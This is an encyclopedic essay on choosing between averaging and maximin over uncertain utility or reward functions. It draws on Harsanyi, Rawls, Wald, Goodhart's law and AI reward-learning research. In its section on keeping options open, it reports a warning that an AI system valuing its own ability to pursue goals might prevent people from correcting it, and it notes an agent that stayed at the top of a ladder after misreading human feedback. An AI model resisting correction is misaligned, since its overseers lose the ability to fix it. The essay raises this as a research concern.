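# Averaging or taking the minimum over uncertain utility functions

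## Choosing under several candidate utility functions

Choosing between averaging and taking the minimum over uncertain utility functions is a problem in decision theory, ethics and AI design. A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. Sometimes the function itself is uncertain, whereas most work in decision theory assumes it is known and treats only the consequences as uncertain. A government may not know how much weight the interests of future people deserve, and the designer of an AI system may have three plausible accounts of what its users want and no way to tell which is correct. Each account is a *candidate utility function*. In AI work, where the number is the reward that a system learns to obtain, it is called a candidate reward function.

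The candidate utility functions rank the options differently, so the chooser needs a rule for combining them. One rule weights each candidate's score by the probability that the candidate is correct and picks the option with the highest sum. Another picks the option whose lowest score under any candidate is highest. The two rules can lead to very different choices, mainly because they differ in how much they give up to protect against a mistake about values.

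### What the numbers mean

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order, such as 1, 2 and 300, can represent that ranking, but evaluating a gamble also requires knowing how much better one option is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which uses this example, explains how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured this. Their method offers the person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, or 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

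The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the new numbers would lead to the same decision in every lottery. In general, if u describes a person's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any b and any positive a. This change preserves the order of the options and the ratios between differences. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Temperature scales work the same way. A rise of 20°C is twice a rise of 10°C, and this stays true when both are converted to Fahrenheit, but a day at 20°C is not "twice as hot" as one at 10°C.

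Two people might agree on the whole ranking, down to the 3/4, even though one would be overjoyed in Cardiff and the other would merely put up with it. Their utility functions are identical, so we can't tell from them whose gain is larger. The same problem arises when we compare two candidate utility functions. Any rule that adds or compares scores across candidates needs a common scale that the functions themselves don't provide, and rescaling one candidate can change which option the rule picks.

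### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows the ordinary kind of uncertainty. Jill is treating a man for a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it without curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If his death has a utility of −100, a full cure 100 and partial relief 90, then each risky drug has an *expected utility*, the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. The safe drug has an expected utility of 90, so Jill should prescribe it, even though she is certain it is not the best of the three.

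Jill knows what she wants and lacks only a fact. By contrast, Alice, an example in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), is uncertain about morality. She has £20, which would buy her a pleasant meal out or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and learning more about malaria would not settle that question. Her *credences*, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, range over moral views instead of outcomes. Here a credence is the probability that the chooser gives to a candidate utility function being the correct one.

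Decision theorists usually draw a table with acts as rows, possible states of the world as columns and an outcome in each cell. If we replace the states with candidate utility functions, Alice's problem has the same form as Jill's. MacAskill and colleagues think the problems are similar enough for the same rule to work for both, at least where the theories are comparable and the credences are well defined. However, each of Alice's columns has its own scale, while Jill's numbers share one from the start because a single utility function scores everything that could happen to her patient.

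Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden would object to Alice's reasoning at an earlier step. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her doubts about the principles. Whether or not they are right about ethics, their objection hardly applies to the AI designer. What a group of users wants is a fact about those users, so a designer who is unsure of it is much closer to Jill's position than to Alice's.

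A simpler approach is to act on the most probable candidate and ignore the rest. Ted Lockhart named this policy "My Favorite Theory". It looks reckless when the credences are close, since someone 51 per cent sure that an animal's suffering does not matter could inflict any amount of it for a trivial human benefit. The policy's choice also depends on how the candidates are divided, because a candidate with a credence of 0.5 can lose its lead if one splits it into several slightly different versions. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the policy, abandoned it in 2022 because it can lead an agent to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation, according to every theory she finds at all credible, than another series available to her.

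### Goodhart's law

A more general reason for some caution is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when someone optimises it strongly. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the law to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remarks on monetary measures that broke down once central banks had adopted them as targets. Goodhart's own version, which Manheim and Garrabrant reproduce in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), concerned statistical regularities that collapse when people try to use them for control. The best-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

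In 2009 the New Zealand government set hospitals the target of admitting, discharging or transferring 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied four hospitals, using six years of records and 68 interviews. The hospital with the worst figures rose from 55.5 per cent to 97.8 per cent by the end of 2012. The target did improve how hospitals handled patients, but staff also stopped the clock for people who were still waiting and moved others into short-stay units to avoid a breach. There are traces of this in the records. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about a tenth should have had exactly 360, the last minute that met the target, but at one hospital the share reached 24 per cent. Most importantly, gaming grew after the hospitals had made their real gains,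 so pressure that had at first helped patients increasingly improved only the recorded figures.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on the distribution of the error, the gap between measure and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the analysis to errors that are correlated with the goal. They treat the measure as goal plus error and study the average value of the goal among cases where the measure exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. If goal and error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal has twice the variance of the error, their formula gives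 an average of about two thirds of the threshold, which rises without limit as the threshold does.

In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed, so enormous errors are rare but not negligibly rare, and large errors are tied to low values of the goal. The expected value of the goal then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. For one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts that expected value to a quarter. The example is constructed, and real errors may well be less extreme, but someone who chooses by a measure cannot see its error.

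A candidate utility function is a measure of this kind, so if it is slightly wrong, the option that scores highest on it may do so because of the error. Having several candidates offers a partial check, since an option that scores well because of an error in one may do badly on the others. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest, as future work, that combining several measures could weaken the effect. How one combines them then matters a good deal.

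### The average and the minimum

Take n candidates u₁, …, uₙ with credences p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1. The *Bayesian average* of an option x, also called the Bayesian mixture, is

U(x) = p₁·u₁(x) + p₂·u₂(x) + … + pₙ·uₙ(x)

and the averaging rule is to choose the option with the highest U(x). Moral philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. *Maximin* replaces the sum with the lowest term,

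m(x) = the smallest of u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x)

and the rule is to choose the option with the highest m(x). The credences do not appear in it.

Here are four options, P, Q, R and S, evaluated under three candidate utility functions, A, B and C. We assume for now that the three functions share a common scale.

| Option | A (credence 0.5) | B (credence 0.3) | C (credence 0.2) | Bayesian average | Minimum |
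|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | 14 | −20 | **8.2** | −20 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| R | 9 | 7 | −1 | 6.4 | −1 |
| S | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The average for P is 0.5 × 16 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 + 4.2 − 4 = 8.2, the highest of the four, so averaging picks P. Maximin ranks P last and picks S, which has the lowest average but the highest minimum score, 2.5, just above Q's 2.

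In the average, the −20 takes off four points, which the gains under A and B more than offset. The average does not reflect the spread of scores, so an option that scored 8.2 under all three candidates would tie with P despite carrying no risk. The ranking also depends on the credences. If A and B stay in a ratio of five to three while the credence in C rises from 0.2, P stays ahead until C reaches about 0.27, where R overtakes it. Q takes the lead at about 0.61 and S at about 0.69. The choice of P is therefore less secure than the table suggests for someone whose credence of 0.2 in C could as easily have been 0.3.

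Maximin threw away far more. It still picks S if P's scores under A and B rise to 1,600 and 1,400, or if the credence in C falls to one in a million. But if C is removed from the list, the minima become 14, 3, 7 and 2.5, and maximin picks P. The choice therefore depends entirely on whether C counts as a candidate, which is strange when C might be barely credible. Even the narrow win over Q is odd, since S scores half a point more than Q under C but one and a half points less under A and half a point less under B.

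Whether that makes maximin foolish depends on where the credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 came from. MacAskill and colleagues mention an analogy from ordinary uncertainty about facts, where one might favour expected value for people with definite credences and maximin for people with no idea what credences to assign. Q and R illustrate rules between the two, which average but limit the worst case.

### Hypotheses, people and where the question came from

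The same table can describe two different situations. A, B and C may be three hypotheses about one goal, at most one of which is right. P is then a gamble with a one-in-five chance of a very bad result. Or A, B and C may describe what three groups of people want, with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the groups' shares of the population. All three are then right at once, and P is certain to harm a fifth of the people. This difference affects which rule seems fair.

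In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The statistician Abraham Wald gave the modern worst-case rule its mathematical form in the 1940s, when he proposed judging a statistical procedure by the largest expected loss it could incur under any possible state of the world. John Rawls brought maximin into political philosophy with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their place in it should pick the arrangement whose worst position is best.

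John Harsanyi had already reached the opposite result in 1955. He assumed that choices under risk follow expected utility theory, that everyone counts equally, and that we should choose an option if it is better for each person. He needed little more than these assumptions to derive a form of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total of people's utilities. His theorem applies only to a fixed set of people.

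AI researchers came to the question through the design of rewards. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the one they really desire. Van Roy (2025) makes the same point in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* with the story of King Midas, who asks for everything he touches to become gold and loses his food and his daughter. Writing a correct reward function is easy for chess but close to hopeless for most other things, so researchers often have the system infer one from human choices between pairs of behaviours.

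There are multiple candidates because human choices usually fit more than one reward function. Van Roy describes an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. People comparing clips of play favour progress up the ladder. Those choices fit both a reward for getting the key, with the ladder as a means to it, and a reward for being at the top of the ladder. The trained system climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

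A system that kept both hypotheses open would still need a way to act on them. Stuart Armstrong's 2021 post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* compares averaging with taking the minimum for an AI system that knows which features of the world might matter but not which of them do. Armstrong favors averaging, arguing that any good reason for trusting the minimum is also information that could improve the average.

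## The case for averaging

The best-known argument for averaging is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which concerns groups of people. Replacing the people with candidate utility functions turns the theorem into an argument for averaging over those functions.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version with three premises. The first two are that each person ranks gambles by expected utility and that the moral ranking of gambles also follows expected utility. The third, *Ex-Ante Pareto*, is that a gamble at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. "Ex ante" means that the gambles are compared before anyone knows the outcome. Together, the premises imply that each person has a positive weight, and that one gamble is better than another exactly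 when its weighted sum of expected utilities is higher.

To see why, suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. An apple scores 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry scores 0.5 for Bob. The moral scale runs from 0, where both get coconuts, to 1, where both get bananas. We want to find x, the moral score of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

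Ann and Bob could face either of two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. In both flips, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By Ex-Ante Pareto, the two flips are equally good, so their expected moral scores must match. The first flip's expected score is half of x plus half of 0, and the second's is half the score of "apple for Ann only" plus half the score of "strawberry for Bob only". So x is the sum of the scores of those last two outcomes.

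If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, Pareto requires the moral ranking to match Ann's. Ann values an apple as much as a 0.6 chance of a banana, so "apple for Ann only" scores 0.6w, where w is the moral score of "banana for Ann only". If v is the corresponding score for Bob, then x = 0.6w + 0.5v. The same weights w and v apply to every other allocation of fruit.

Harsanyi's proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, but Harsanyi did not state it until 1992. Later proofs drop the assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit. Harsanyi also conceded, in a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), that he needed an extra postulate to rule out negative weights, because his original premise required only that society be indifferent whenever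 all its members are. The result is fairly robust to violations of the Pareto conditions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) allows violations up to a fixed size and proves that the group's utility function then lies within half that size of a weighted sum.

### From a society to one uncertain agent

Now let Ann and Bob stand for two candidate utility functions. Ex-Ante Pareto becomes the principle that if one gamble ranks at least as high as another under every candidate, the chooser should rank it at least as high too. This is very hard to deny. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists a person torn between moral theories and an AI agent acting for a collection of humans as possible applications.

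In some ways the theorem fits one uncertain agent better than it fits a society. An egalitarian may prefer the first of the two coin flips because it always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off. But if Ann and Bob are rival hypotheses about a single goal, only one of their scores will turn out to matter, so it makes no difference whether the two rise and fall together. A single agent also has one set of beliefs about the facts, while members of a society may disagree. Harsanyi built on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) recount, and that theory takes the probabilities as given. Two people with different beliefs might both welcome a bet because each is sure the other will lose, which is a poor reason for society to welcome it.

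However, the theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi drew an analogy with choosing between hypotheses, where a rational person must act as if she had assigned them probabilities. Once the candidate utility functions share a scale, the weights must equal the credences to give the Bayesian average. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord justify using credences as weights by analogy with Jill's choice of drug.

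Alice, from the earlier example, can spend £20 on a meal or on bed nets. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that her obligations to strangers are weak. On that view, the meal scores 5 and the nets 2. On the view that her obligations are strong, the meal scores −10 and the nets 20. The expected choiceworthiness is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 for the meal and 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 for the nets. She should buy the nets, even though she thinks the meal is probably the better choice. The nets have the higher expected choiceworthiness whenever her credence in strong obligations exceeds one in eleven, because the gap between the two scores is ten times as large on that view.

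Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums applies to a single choice, so anyone who rejects them has to reject one of its premises. It doesn't rely on gains and losses evening out over many gambles, as they do for an insurance company. That common defence of expected value is weak when the uncertainty is about values, because if candidate C from the earlier table is correct, it is correct every time, and an agent that keeps choosing options like P will do badly every time.

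One might reject the premise that every candidate is an expected utility function. Hänni doubts that deontology, the view that morality consists of duties, corresponds to a rational ranking of ways the universe could be. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object to putting all outcomes on one numerical scale. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people believe. Their planning system ranks moral theories in order of priority instead of giving them credences, and searches for the action least likely to lead to regret over a foreseeable and avoidable violation. The problem in the injury example seems to me to be two badly chosen numbers, since a utility function can assign any score to ten injuries. Hänni's doubt is more serious, because a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences gives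 a lie no finite score, and it is unclear how to include such a theory in an average.

Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. If each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with none have about 3.2. The sum is higher for the equal split, although total well-being is the same. Sen's point undermines Harsanyi's case for classical utilitarianism, but it doesn't count against averaging over candidates. It shows that a weighted sum can be quite cautious about the underlying goods if the candidates are.

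### Fair lotteries

Peter Diamond made the most famous objection to the theorem in 1967. The economist Uzi Segal illustrates it with a single kidney that two patients need equally. Giving it to the first patient produces utilities of 1 and 0, giving it to the second produces 0 and 1, and flipping a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5. The sum is 1 in all three cases, so on Harsanyi's view the flip is no better than giving the kidney to the first patient outright. Diamond thought the flip was plainly better, because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

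Diamond rejected the idea that the moral ranking follows expected utility, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either. *Fairness and risk attitudes* presents the conflict as a breach of *State Dominance*, roughly the rule that one option cannot be better than another if it is no better in any state of the world. If the coin lands heads, both the fair and unfair policies give the kidney to the first patient. If it lands tails, they give it to different patients, which is equally good, so the fair policy does better in neither state.

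Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted randomising had any moral value of its own. Even if it did, he added, an explicit draw would be superfluous, because the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of ending up in either patient's position. This is unlikely to satisfy the second patient. A better reply is to include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome, so that "gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "gets the kidney by favouritism" are different outcomes with different utilities. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that this reply has some merit, but notes that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction.

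Maximin conflicts with Harsanyi's argument at the same point as Diamond's objection. Suppose the two patients stand for two candidate utility functions. Giving the kidney to either patient has a minimum score of 0, while the coin flip has an expected score of 0.5 under both functions, so a maximin chooser who compares expected scores will prefer the flip. Diamond preferred it because a patient who never had a chance can complain of unfair treatment. That reason doesn't apply here, since a mistaken hypothesis about what someone wants has no claim to a fair chance. It does apply when the candidate functions represent different groups of people, which is one reason to be careful about carrying Harsanyi's conclusion over from one case to the other.

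### Undominated options and the shape of the frontier

Another argument, a geometrical one, doesn't assume that the chooser already has a utility function. We can plot each option as a point, with its score under candidate A on the horizontal axis and its score under candidate B on the vertical. An option is *undominated*, or Pareto optimal, if no other option scores at least as high under both candidates and higher under one. The undominated options form the *frontier*, which lies along the upper right edge of the cloud of points.

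If the chooser can mix options, by tossing a coin or dividing time or money between them, then every point on the straight line between two available points is also available. The set of available points is therefore convex. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a *supporting line*, a straight line that leaves the rest of the set on one side. All points on this line have the same weighted sum of scores, for weights that depend on its slope, and no available option has a higher sum. *A fungibility theorem* uses this reasoning to prove that every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) uses the same geometry to give a short proof of Harsanyi's theorem.

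The shape of the frontier determines how sensitive the choice is to the weights. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a digital assistant booking a flight. Its owner says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought the cheapest. One candidate reward function subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour.

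| Flight | Score if time matters most | Score if cost matters most | Average at equal credences | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −82 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** | **−47** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −56 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −82 |

On a graph, the four flights form a curve that bulges outwards. Near the middle, a small loss on one score brings a large gain on the other, so averaging tends to favour a compromise. The five-hour flight has the highest average when the credence in the first candidate is between about 0.13 and 0.59, and the two-hour flight does from there to about 0.81. The extreme flights are best only below 0.13 or above 0.81. Maximin also selects the five-hour flight, so the two rules may not differ much when the curve has this shape.

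On a flat frontier, each one-point gain under A comes with a one-point loss under B, so all the undominated options have the same weighted sum when the weights are equal. With credences of 0.51 in A and 0.49 in B, averaging picks the best option under A. If the credences are swapped, it picks the best option under B. A tiny change in the evidence can therefore move the decision from one extreme to the other, which is much of why averaging looks reckless.

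The supporting-line result gives only limited support to the Bayesian average, because it applies to every undominated option, including the ones that maximin picks. Someone who picks option S in the earlier table can also be described as averaging, but with a weight on C of more than three times its stated credence. The result also requires that options can be mixed. If the only options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the third is undominated, but no weights give it the highest average.

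The argument is stronger over a series of choices. Suppose an agent first chooses between (3, 0) and (1, 1), and then between (0, 3) and (1, 1). If it applies maximin to each choice separately, it takes (1, 1) both times and ends up with (2, 2). An averager with equal credences takes (3, 0) and then (0, 3), and ends up with (3, 3), which is better under both candidates. A defender of maximin can answer that the rule should apply to the agent's whole policy, in which case it also reaches (3, 3). But then the right choice today depends on every other choice the agent will make. An averager can take these choices one at a time, because picking the option with the highest average each time also gives the total with the highest average.

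### The robot that goes left

When the frontier is flat, averaging serves one candidate and ignores the other. Stuart Armstrong defended averaging even in this case in a 2019 post, *When Goodharting is optimal*. He imagines a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One candidate reward function rewards each turn spent on the left square, and the other rewards each turn spent on the right square. If the first function is even slightly more probable, the averaging robot goes left and stays there for ever.

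Suppose a robot starts in the centre of three squares and has 100 turns. Someone who cares only about the right-hand reward must approve a policy before learning which function will be more probable. If the robot goes to the likelier side and stays, she has an even chance of 100 points or none, so she expects 50. If it walks back and forth, it spends half its turns in the centre and only a quarter on the right, so she gets 25. She should therefore approve the one-sided policy, and so should someone who cares only about the left, although they will disagree once they learn which function is more probable.

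The margin is narrower than this comparison suggests. The robot could spend 50 turns on the left, one crossing the centre and 49 on the right, for an average of 49.5 instead of 50. With linear rewards, dividing the turns loses almost nothing but gains nothing either. A little curvature is enough to make dividing them the better choice. If each reward is the square root of the number of turns on its square, and we ignore the crossing, the best division is 52 turns to 48 at a credence of 0.51, 69 to 31 at 0.6, and 99 to 1 at 0.9. Armstrong found that even when returns diminish only very slightly, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often. He suspects that this is why one-sided outcomes alarm us. We know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is a bad one, but under the linear reward functions we write down, giving up fun for twice the friendship is an even trade.

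Ex-ante approval also depends on an equal chance of being served. A learning process that favours simple functions will tend to give low credence to a correct but complicated function, and someone who cares about that function should withhold approval. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to guarantee. He also requires that the candidate functions share a suitable scale and include the correct one.

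Matters are worse when one candidate's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a turn on either side earns 10 points under one function and loses 12 under the other. Someone with an even chance of being served then expects to lose 1 point a turn, and would rather the robot stayed in the centre. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the averaging robot still goes left, since 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. The expected loss of 1 point assumes that the credences carry no information about which function is correct. If the likelier function is in fact correct six times out of ten, someone who wants the correct function served expects to gain 1.2 points a turn and should approve.

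### Keeping options open

If an agent will get no further evidence about which reward function is correct, averaging amounts to ordinary planning with a single reward function, the mean of the candidates. The agent's behaviour can't depend on which candidate is correct, so only the mean affects its expected score. If the agent expects more evidence, averaging gives it a reason to avoid committing itself until that evidence arrives.

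Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse an AI system whose designer knows the true reward function and reveals it at some random time t. After that the system simply does what is best under the true function. Before it, the system knows only the probabilities. Write R̄(s) for the mean reward in state s, and V(s) for the average, across the candidates, of the most reward that the system could obtain from s onwards if it knew which candidate was true. With a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards, the expected value of the system's behaviour is

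E[R̄(s₀) + γ·R̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹·R̄(sₜ₋₁)] + E[γᵗ·V(sₜ)]

where E is the expectation over t and the states reached. The first part is the mean reward collected before the revelation. The second is the system's remaining ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. Turner and colleagues rescale the second part, leave out the reward for the current step, and call the result POWER.

Suppose a kitchen robot has two steps and one piece of dough, which it can make into a cake or the base of an avocado toast. It has credence 0.6 that its owner wants the cake and 0.4 that she wants the toast. The dish she wants is worth 10 and the other is worth 0. She will say which she wants before the second step. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

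| First step | Mean reward now | Discounted ability later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake the cake | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Make the toast | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Keep the dough | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | **9** |

Waiting is better because the average of the best rewards, 10, is higher than the best average reward, 6. Without the owner's answer, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robot should bake the cake at once. If her answer is uncertain, the robot should wait when the chance that she answers in time is above one in six.

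The theorem gives intuitive results in two extreme cases. As the expected time of the revelation goes to infinity, the best the system can do is maximise the mean reward. If every state has the same mean reward, only keeping options open matters. If the chance p of a revelation is the same at every step, the problem reduces to ordinary planning with a reward of (1 − p)·R̄(s) + p·V(s) and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. This makes it far easier to solve, because problems with hidden information are generally intractable.

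Turner and colleagues tested whether preserving options helps an agent in two small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised its given reward with a cautious one that was also penalised whenever an action changed how well it could do on 20 random reward functions. They then scored both agents as if each had learned a new true reward function after ten steps. In the first world, where a careless agent pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, the cautious agent did better on 78 per cent of 1,000 random reward functions. In the second, where a careless agent bumps into a pacing human, it did better on only 49 per cent, and Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. For randomly drawn goals, then, caution had a clear benefit in the first world and roughly none in the typical case in the second.

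Maximin can also favour keeping options open. A maximin robot would keep the dough, since it can then score 9 under either candidate. If it can't randomise, it will wait for any chance of an answer, however small, because baking either dish now has a minimum score of 0. Averaging also puts a value on waiting that the robot can compare with the value of acting.

The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot affect when the designer reveals the true reward. Turner and colleagues warn that a real system that values its own ability to achieve goals might prevent people from correcting it. In that case, the second term of the formula would reward the wrong thing.

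Krasheninnikov and colleagues address the earlier question of where the credences come from. An agent may infer one reward function from what a person says and another from what she does, and the two may conflict because at least one of the inferences rests on a faulty model. Bayes' rule then works badly, since every possible reward function looks very improbable given one source or the other. They propose that the agent fall back on a broader distribution over reward functions and maximise expected reward under that. The agent then has to balance getting reward now, learning more about the true reward, and preserving its ability to act on what it learns.

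The simplest way to combine two conflicting reward functions is to add them up and keep only the total. Krasheninnikov and colleagues identify this with Harsanyi's weighted sum and use it as a baseline. Keeping only the sum discards too much information for an agent that will learn more, because an agent with one fixed reward function has no reason to wait for what it might learn. The agent should instead compare whole plans, including what it will do after each possible answer, by their average reward. Computing that average requires the full distribution over reward functions.

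How much an agent waits depends on how broad that distribution is. In their simulated kitchen, a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't undo either step. One input reward function gives 3 points for cake and the other gives 3 for toast, while both give 1 for pasta. A distribution confined to the behaviour that the two inputs recommend covers only making cake and making toast, so the robot makes dough. A broader one allows that both inputs may be wrong about which dish is best and that pasta might be best instead, so the robot leaves the flour alone. Neither distribution is simply correct, because the broader one protects the agent against more mistakes in its inputs but makes less use of what they agree on.

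## The case for the minimum

Averaging requires a credence for each candidate utility function, and a small change in the credences can change which option is chosen. The first argument for taking the minimum is that some people have no good way to set these credences.

### Wald's statistician and Rawls's citizens

In Abraham Wald's decision theory, a statistician must choose a procedure for acting on data before seeing the data. Suppose a shop receives a crate of light bulbs. The crate is either good, with one bulb in ten faulty, or bad, with six in ten faulty. Accepting a bad crate costs the shop 100, and returning a good one costs 50. The shop can accept the crate unseen, return it unseen, or test one bulb and return the crate only if the bulb fails.

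| Procedure | Expected loss if the crate is good | Expected loss if it is bad | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unseen | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Return unseen | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Test one bulb | 5 | 40 | **40** |

Of these three procedures, Wald's rule picks the test. It uses ordinary probabilities for which bulb comes out of the crate, and takes the worst case only over the kind of crate, for which the shop has no probability. If the shop knew that one crate in twenty was bad, it would expect to lose 6.75 by testing and only 5 by accepting the crate unseen, so it should skip the test. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes Wald's 1950 remark that his solution seems reasonable when a prior distribution, the set of probabilities held before seeing the data, "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter", as in the shop's original situation.

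Rawls also left his citizens without a prior, by placing them behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he held that their most rational choice would be his two principles of justice. The first guarantees equal basic liberties, and the second includes the *difference principle*, which judges institutions by how well the worst-off person does under them. Experimenters have since studied what people choose in similar conditions, but Rawls's claim was about what it would be rational to choose.

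Rawls thought maximin an unusual rule. In *A Theory of Justice*, he defended it only for situations where the choosers have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, where they care little about gains above the level that maximin secures, and where the other options could leave them with something they could hardly accept.

Caring little about further gains and finding some outcomes intolerable are good reasons for caution when the scores are incomes. If the scores are utilities, however, they should already reflect both. Someone who hardly cares about a second million assigns it less utility than the first, and an intolerable outcome has a very low score, which lowers the average. For true utilities, the case for the minimum therefore depends on the missing probabilities. Rawls's other two features matter again when the scores are just points or dollars, which may not reflect how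 the value of each additional unit changes.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which missing probabilities seem to matter by themselves. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Many people are indifferent between black and red within each urn, yet prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

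No single set of probabilities can produce these preferences. Anyone who prefers A to B both for black and for red must think that B's chance of each color is below one half, which is impossible because the two chances have to add up to 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) suggest that such a person has too little information to settle on one prior, so she considers a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. Suppose she thinks the chance of black from urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and her utility is the number of dollars. A bet on black from B is then worth 30, its expected utility when the chance of black is 0.3. A bet on red from B is also worth 30, its expected utility when the chance of black is 0.7. The bets on urn A are each worth 50.

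Their theorem states exactly which preferences have this form. Several of the axioms are common to most theories of choice. The person can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive. If one act is at least as good as another in every state of the world, she ranks it at least as high. If she prefers f to g and g to h, then some lottery between f and h is better than g and another is worse, so no outcome is infinitely good or bad. A technical axiom rules out indifference among all acts.

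The remaining two axioms separate the theory from expected utility. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. She might like it more because the acts can hedge each other, as the bets on urn B do. If a fair coin decides whether she bets on black or on red, she wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 50 although each bet alone is worth 30. Expected utility rules out this strict preference, because the mixture's value would be the average of two equal values.

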